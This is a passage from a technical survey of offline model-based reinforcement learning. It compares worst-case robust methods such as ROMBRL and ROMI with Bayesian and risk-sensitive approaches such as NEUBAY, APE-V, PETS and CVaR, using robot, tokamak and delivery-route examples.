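The simplest scheme alternates between improving the policy against the current model and worsening the model for the current policy. This ignores the fact that a change in the policy will change the model's response. At the best response the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $\phi$ is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the response moves with $\theta$, and the chain rule then gives the leader's gradient for a fixed $\lambda$:

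$$\nabla_\theta J-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi}\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J.$$

ROMBRL's full update also accounts for changes in $\lambda$, which rises while the model is outside the set and falls while it is inside. The model has to be updated much faster than $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ much faster than the policy. Inverting a matrix with a row for every model parameter would take far too much computation, so the program approximates the inverse from a limited number of sampled gradients. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

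On one dataset from the simulated walker, alternating updates gave the lowest return, the correction with a fixed $\lambda$ helped slightly, and the full method did much better. Only the full method adjusted $\lambda$, which may explain much of the gain. A small shift along the edge of the set doesn't change the return when the model is exactly the worst one on that edge. The full correction is then zero, so it can only help while the model lags behind the policy.

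#### The bound

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that solves the robust problem, $\pi^*$ any policy to compare it with, and $P^\star$ the true model. If $P^\star$ is in the set, then

$$J(\hat\pi,P^\star)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}J(\hat\pi,P)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}J(\pi^*,P).$$

The first inequality holds because the true model is one of the candidates, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case. It remains to show that $\pi^*$ does not do much worse in any model in the set than it does in reality. This requires accurate predictions only where $\pi^*$ goes. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $N$ transitions, Chen and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

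$$J(\pi^*,P^\star)-J(\hat\pi,P^\star)\le\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon+c\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ell}{N}}+\tfrac{\ell}{N}\Big)},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{2|\mathcal U|}{\delta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The coverage term $C$ compares a model's average squared total variation error under $\pi^*$ with its average on the data, and takes the largest ratio over all candidate models. It can't exceed the coverage ratio for state-action pairs. It can be much smaller if any model that is wrong where $\pi^*$ goes is also noticeably wrong on the data.

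The paper gives a formula for an $\epsilon$ large enough to include the true model in a tabular problem. With 1,000 records for each of the widget shop's 18 state-action pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.028. At $\gamma=0.9$ and with perfect coverage ($C=1$), the $4\epsilon$ term alone then allows a loss of 34, although no policy can earn more than 10. Getting that term below 10 would take roughly 15,000 records per pair.

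For continuous states, the corresponding formula assumes many records of each distinct state-action pair, but robot data seldom contain exactly the same pair twice. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but a robot's designer can't use it to decide how large to make the set of plausible models.

#### Noisy robots and a simulated tokamak

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL on twelve standard datasets from three simulated robots. During evaluation, they added random noise to every change in state, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change. ROMBRL's average score was 77.7, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, compared with 70.7 for MOBILE, the next best method. ROMBRL came first on seven datasets and second on four.

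They also tested it on three tasks that involved controlling a tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make the plasma's density, rotation or normalized pressure follow a target. The table shows the average robot scores on the nine datasets that had noiseless results available, and the average tracking error on the tokamak tasks, where lower is better. CQL and EDAC learn values without a transition model.

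| Method | Robots, no noise | Robots, with noise | Tokamak error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | 47.1 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 155.5 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | 90.4 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 167.6 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 68.3 |

ROMBRL scored about three points below MOBILE without noise and eight points above it with noise. On the tokamak tasks, ROMBRL was best for density and rotation, and EDAC was best for pressure. Noise reduced CQL's score only slightly, and CQL had the second-lowest tokamak error, although it has no uncertainty set of models.

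The noise tests measure tolerance to a change in the environment after data collection, which is a different problem from gaps in the data. Chen and colleagues report that the best $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the disturbance, so a designer has to know roughly how large a disturbance to expect. The noiseless scores of the other methods came from a public repository, so it is less certain how much noise lowered their scores. Each result averages three training runs. The tokamak was simulated by an ensemble of neural networks trained on records from the DIII-D device in San Diego, and ROMBRL did not control real plasma in these tests.

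### Looking for bad states nearby

ROMI, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose in place of RAMBO, looks for low values near each recorded next state. For a transition $(s,a,s')$, the program samples several states $\tilde s_i$ within a distance $\xi$ of $s'$ and finds the lowest value among them. The model's predictions should have about that value on average, so the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat s\sim P_\psi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(\hat s)\big]-\min_i V(\tilde s_i)\Big)^2.$$

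This is a cautious version of a value-aware loss. If a robot's recorded next position is 0.3 metres from a staircase, setting $\xi=0.1$ metres leaves that position's value almost unchanged, while $\xi=0.5$ metres gives it the value of a fall.

Training on the robust loss alone would let the model predict any state with the right value, however unlike the real one. ROMI therefore fits the model by weighted maximum likelihood. A second network learns to weight each recorded transition so that the fitted model's robust loss is small. On two datasets, removing this weighting increased the errors in multi-step predictions and lowered the policy's score.

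Qiao and colleagues derive the loss from an uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They state that the worst case over this set equals the average of the lowest nearby values, but the two can differ. Suppose the recorded position has a value of 60 and is one metre from stairs with a value of 0. An average distance of 0.5 metres allows a distribution in which the robot ends up on the stairs half the time, for an expected value of 30. A search within 0.5 metres of the recorded position doesn't reach the stairs. ROMI's loss is therefore less pessimistic than the uncertainty set from which it is derived.

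ROMI still worked better than RAMBO. Without added noise, it averaged 79.5 on the twelve robot datasets, compared with 67.0 for RAMBO, 71.5 for MOBILE and 77.3 for Count-MORL, which penalizes rarely recorded actions. MOBILE's original experiments trained for three times as long. On nine datasets from a second benchmark, ROMI averaged 52.5 and RAMBO 42.5, but CQL reached 51.8. Raising $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 on one HalfCheetah dataset steadily lowered the estimated values and never caused a collapse. The designer has to choose $\xi$ before training, and the extra network adds computation.

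### A walking robot trained on recorded data

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's reward penalty to legged robots. Its model, RWM-O, has five output heads on a shared recurrent network and uses the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty $u$. The policy trains on 100-step rollouts.

Researchers compared several penalty weights on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With weights of 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but under the real dynamics the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With weights of 2.0 or more, the robot often just stood still. With a weight of 1.0, the robot walked, and the policy's predicted rewards matched its performance. In simulated tests on ANYmal D, a humanoid and a robot arm, the penalized method did better than versions without a penalty, mainly on the walking tasks.

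Li and colleagues then trained a policy without a physics simulator, using about an hour of recordings (some 180,000 transitions) from the real ANYmal D. The robot had collected the data mostly by itself, following random velocity commands inside a safety boundary. The policy ran on the robot, which they believe is the first real-robot demonstration of model-based walking learned from offline data. They provide a video but no scores, so it is hard to tell how well the policy worked or how much the penalty contributed on the real robot.

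The recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions. A penalty suits such data because it keeps the policy close to behaviour that is known to work. But Singh found a growing mismatch between disagreement and error in RWM-U, a model from the same group, so no constant weight would turn disagreement into a reliable limit on the error.

### What caution costs

The guarantee fails if the true model is outside the set. If every candidate model of the vehicle on the track predicts that it moves freely, even the worst one omits the wall. A larger set helps only if the model class includes the kind of failure that actually occurs. Outdated records cause the same problem. The lower end of the long route's 95% region is 0.71, but the true chance is 0.40 after the bridge closes.

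Even a correct model class doesn't guarantee the stated confidence, because the drop of 1.92 comes from a large-sample approximation. Suppose a route's true chance of arrival is 0.50 and the robot tries it three times. The region excludes the true value if all three trips succeed or all three fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so its actual coverage is 75% rather than 95%. For three arrivals in three trips, the region's lower limit is 0.53, while an exact one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.37.

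Covering many state-action pairs at once requires wider regions. If 18 independent regions each contain the truth 95% of the time, all 18 do so together only 40% of the time. For all 18 to contain it 95% of the time, each must do so about 99.7% of the time. By the same approximation, the region for three arrivals in three trips would then include arrival probabilities as low as 0.23.

A wider set of plausible models makes the guarantee more reliable but less useful. Once the set is wide enough, every policy has an equally bad worst case, and the robust objective can no longer rank them. This happens immediately for a robot that has tried none of its routes, since each has a worst case of 0. With plentiful data, caution may also reduce performance more than the errors it prevents would, as the comparison of nominal and robust controllers in linear problems suggests.

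The planner also rejects good options that are missing from the data. It will never take the third route, even if that route succeeds 95% of the time, because it always fails under one of the plausible models. If the only well-tested route succeeds 30% of the time, the robust planner will choose it over any untried route, no matter how many of the plausible models predict that the untried route is better. In offline learning, the planner can't correct this mistake because it collects no new data.

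## Planning for the average over plausible models

A worst-case planner treats a model with a one-in-a-million chance of being true the same as one that is almost certain. A Bayesian planner instead weights each model by its posterior probability and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{P\sim p(P\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,P)\big].$$

With a uniform prior for each route, the delivery robot's posterior means are 0.794 for the long route, 0.80 for the short route and 0.50 for the untried one. Only these means matter for a single trip, and the short route's is the highest by less than a percentage point. The rest of the posterior also matters over repeated trips.

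### Averaging returns and averaging models

For a single trip, planning in a single model that averages the plausible ones gives the same answer as averaging the returns. Over several steps, this shortcut can be badly wrong, for example when a delivery requires ten crossings of the same route and fails if any crossing fails.

| Chance of completing the delivery | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
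| In the average model | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Averaged over the posterior | 0.111 | 0.286 |

The average model gives each crossing of the short route a fresh 80% chance, and $0.8^{10}$ is 0.107. But all ten crossings depend on the same unknown number $p$. After three arrivals in three trips, its posterior density is $4p^3$, so the correct average is

$$\int_0^1 p^{10}\cdot 4p^3\,dp=\frac{4}{14}.$$

In some plausible models the short route almost never fails, so nearly every delivery succeeds. The two calculations agree if the policy never uses the same state-action pair twice and the beliefs about different pairs are independent.

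A program that estimates the Bayesian objective by simulation has to draw one model and keep it for the whole rollout. MBPO instead draws a new ensemble member at every step, which amounts to simulating the average model.

### Why the best policy needs a memory

Acting also reveals which model is true. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the belief $b$ over models changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(P)\;\propto\;b(P)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

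The best action depends on this belief as well as on the state. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the pair $(s,b)$ as the state of a larger decision problem, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Duff described in 2002. The policy that solves this problem accounts for how beliefs will change at every future step, as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. It therefore tries an uncertain action when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from trying it.

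Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, apply this idea to learning from a fixed dataset. They call the problem an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process because the agent observes the state but not which of the plausible models is correct. The policy's weights don't change after training, but it takes the history of the current episode as input, so it can adapt its actions to what has happened so far.

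Ghosh and colleagues prove that ignoring the history can greatly increase the number of steps an agent needs. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, $n$ steps from each end. One end has an exit, but the agent can't tell which from the data. An agent with a memory can walk to one end and, if it finds no exit, turn around and walk to the other. This takes $n$ or $3n$ steps, for an average of $2n$. A memoryless policy has to use the same action probabilities every time it returns to a position, even after it has checked one end, and it needs at least about $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n=100$, that is at least about 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the agent with a memory.

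### What a test trip is worth

The delivery robot can also learn as it goes. The table gives the expected number of arrivals under the posterior for several simple plans.

| Plan | 100 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 79.4 | 794 |
| Always take the short route | 80.0 | 800 |
| Take the short route ten times, then keep the better of the two | 84.6 | 850 |
| Also take the third route ten times, then keep the best of the three | 81.7 | 855 |

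The ten test trips on the short route lose no arrivals on average, since its posterior mean is slightly higher than the long route's. If at least eight succeed, the robot keeps using the short route, and otherwise it switches. Ten trips on the third route lose about 3.5 arrivals on average, which the robot recovers only if it has several hundred trips left. The best Bayesian policy would do at least as well as any of these plans, because it could stop an unpromising test early.

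A worst-case planner with no memory follows the first plan. A robot that always takes the route with the highest maximum-likelihood estimate can stop taking the short route after one early failure. Using the posterior mean does not solve this. A failure on the next trip would lower the mean from 0.80 to 0.67, even though there would still be a 27% chance that the short route's true arrival chance is above 0.794.

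Posterior sampling is a way to explore that takes less computation. Before each trip, the robot draws one model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With the current records, it would choose the short route 54% of the time, the long route 32% and the third route 14%. These shares change as evidence accumulates.

### PILCO and PETS

Early methods averaged over model uncertainty but did not plan actions to reduce it. PILCO (2011) uses a Gaussian process as its transition model and predicts a Gaussian distribution over states at each future step. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost under these predictions. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as combining model learning with policy search. However, PILCO treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, so it misses the effect that explains the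 difference between 0.107 and 0.286 in the ten-crossing example.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Their method, PETS, uses model-predictive control. An evolutionary search proposes action sequences, and PETS scores each one by simulating many copies of the agent, called particles, in the learned models (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a controller for reducing emissions on top of PETS and simulates each particle with the same ensemble member throughout the sequence, as the Bayesian objective requires.

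On the simulated half-cheetah, PETS needed one-eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization, both model-free methods. Chua and colleagues report that it also matched the final performance of model-free methods on several hard tasks. These comparisons show the benefit of a learned model with uncertainty estimates, but not how much of that benefit comes from averaging over models rather than from having a model at all.

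PETS also scores fixed sequences of actions. It replans after every step, but its search cannot represent a plan such as "try the side street and turn back if it is blocked", so it undervalues actions that provide information.

### Training a policy to adapt

Ghosh and colleagues built a method, APE-V, that does train a policy to adapt. They thought a good posterior over transition models was too hard to obtain, so APE-V keeps an ensemble of value functions. During an episode, it gives more weight to the value functions whose predictions fit what has happened so far, and the policy takes these weights as an input.

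In one test, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture indicates the right door, but the agent may misread it. A fixed policy that misreads the picture keeps trying the same locked door, whereas APE-V tries another. APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its five value functions classified the picture correctly. In a maze game, after training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a conservative method. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%.

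APE-V's gains on standard datasets of simulated robots were small. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets seldom leave a policy with several clearly different hypotheses to choose between. APE-V is also not purely Bayesian, because it trained each value function with a conservative method in the robot experiments.

### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues stay closer to the Bayesian objective in NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), released in December 2025. They first tried the idea on the pair of slot machines, with data from only one of them. Some reward models predicted that the unseen machine was better than the familiar one, and others predicted that it was worse.

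They trained agents on this ensemble and tested them over 100 plays, with the unseen machine's true payout chance set between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always played the familiar machine and won about half the time, however good the unseen one was. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen machine briefly before settling on one of the two. It won slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen machine was worse, and much more when that machine was clearly better.

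For robot tasks, NEUBAY trains 128 networks by maximum likelihood and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data. It treats these as equally probable samples from the posterior. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and the history that led to it, and uses one network throughout. The policy and value function are recurrent networks that read the whole history. Training in many models rewards the policy for working out which one it is in, although it doesn't calculate a belief explicitly. NEUBAY doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

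The program stops a rollout when the networks' disagreement exceeds its highest value in the dataset, rather than after a fixed number of steps. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. The longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Conservative methods usually stop within 20 steps.

#### Why longer rollouts helped

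Without a penalty, an overestimated value at the end of a rollout can mislead the policy, as it did in the tests with untrained end states. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the value estimate for the first step is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $\hat h$ the history including the simulated steps and $\hat a$ the policy's action. An error in the final value $Q$ reaches the start multiplied by $\gamma^H$. A longer rollout shrinks that error but relies on more predicted rewards. Suppose the final value is 50 too high, every predicted reward is 0.1 too high and $\gamma=0.99$.

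| Rollout length | Excess from the final value | Excess from rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 64 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 31 |
| 256 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 13 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

Longer rollouts reduce the total here because the reward errors are small. If every predicted reward were 1 too high, longer rollouts would make the estimate worse.

Ni and colleagues tested this by stopping rollouts at lower levels of disagreement on the 28 datasets where NEUBAY scored clearly above zero. The quantile in the table is the share of the recorded data with disagreement below the stopping level.

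| Quantile | Average score, 12 standard walking and running datasets | Datasets with a score of 5 or less, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 0 |

The 0.9 quantile limited rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps. The failed policies' estimated values were far above their actual returns, which supports the explanation.

Long rollouts also require a stable model. NEUBAY's networks use layer normalization, which rescales each layer's features to a fixed size and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on half-cheetah data, predicted states stayed bounded with layer normalization but grew explosively after about ten steps without it.

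#### Where conservative methods still win

NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On one walker dataset, for example, it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4. However, the best conservative model-based method had a higher average score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
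|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 datasets from poor policies and five of seven from middling policies with moderately varied behaviour, but on only three of 15 from middling policies with little variety. Ni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may represent the posterior poorly when coverage is this narrow. On one dataset from a one-legged robot, adding an uncertainty penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On average, though, small penalties made little difference and large ones hurt performance.

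NEUBAY's memory, which lets it adapt, helped much more in mazes than in walking and running tasks. Replacing the recurrent policy with a memoryless one lowered the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 75.8, but raised it on the NeoRL ones from 64.7 to 66.8. For the walking robots, rollout length mattered far more than memory. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory. The exact goal position is hidden in those mazes, so memory may help the robot search for the goal as well as identify the right model.

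Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which was also common practice for the competing methods. A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do this and might get lower scores with any of these methods.

### Priors, posteriors and computation

The Bayesian objective gives the best average return only if the posterior is right, and where data are scarce the posterior depends heavily on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the short route's arrival chance has a 60% probability of exceeding the long route's mean of 0.794. Under the sceptical prior of one imaginary arrival and nine failures, the long route's mean is 0.74, and the short route's arrival chance has a probability of less than one in a thousand of exceeding that mean. The same records therefore make testing the short route look attractive under the first prior and pointless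 under the second.

A neural ensemble has no explicit prior, so its predictions for untried actions depend on details of its design and training. In the slot-machine test, the networks' predictions for the unseen machine happened to fall on both sides of 0.5. If weight decay had made every network predict a payout of 0, the Bayesian agent would have had no reason to try it.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that recent methods directly approximate the posterior over transition models rather than over network weights. This makes the computation manageable, but a hundred equally weighted networks only crudely approximate the full distribution. A policy trained to tell those hundred models apart may respond badly when the real environment matches none of them.

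NEUBAY's average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks rose from 65.9 with five networks to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. These networks are small, with fewer than 15 million parameters in total. On one half-cheetah dataset, using a single graphics processor, training the ensemble took six hours and training the agent took 4.4 hours per run. A hundred copies of Hansen and Wang's 250-million-parameter dynamics model would have 25 billion parameters, so this approach is much harder to apply to large video models.

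### Good averages and rare disasters

A correct posterior doesn't rule out a bad result either. Suppose the robot can take a corridor that earns 6 in every plausible model, or a landing that earns 10 in 95% of them. In the other 5%, the robot falls down the stairs and the return is −50. The landing's average is 7, so a Bayesian planner takes it. Adapting doesn't help, because the robot discovers the danger only by falling. A worst-case planner takes the corridor, and would still do so if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

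Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the two. It is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the outcome that a share $u$ of outcomes fall at or below. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. At $\alpha=0.1$, half of the landing's worst tenth consists of falls, so its score is −20 and the robot takes the corridor. It takes the landing only if $\alpha$ is above 0.75.

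For the three routes, using the posterior from the uniform prior, the scores are:

| Average arrival chance over | Long | Short | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The worst half | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| The worst tenth | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Even mild caution is enough to make the long route the best choice for a single trip.

These scores measure the risk of having the wrong model but leave out chance within a model. Every route would score 0 at $\alpha=0.1$ if CVaR were applied to the outcome of one trip instead, because each fails more than a tenth of the time. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that ignoring chance within a model is natural when a policy runs many times, since good and bad luck average out. A hospital treating one patient may care about both kinds of risk. Rigter therefore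 proposes maximizing the CVaR of the return in the Bayes-adaptive problem, which covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it, and still lets the policy learn as it acts.

The designer still has to choose $\alpha$. CVaR also relies on the least likely part of the posterior, which a small ensemble represents badly. If models that predict the fall hold 5% of the posterior probability, there is a 77% chance that none of five sampled models predicts it, and a 0.6% chance that none of a hundred does. Real ensembles may do worse, because networks trained on the same data tend to fail to predict the same dangers.
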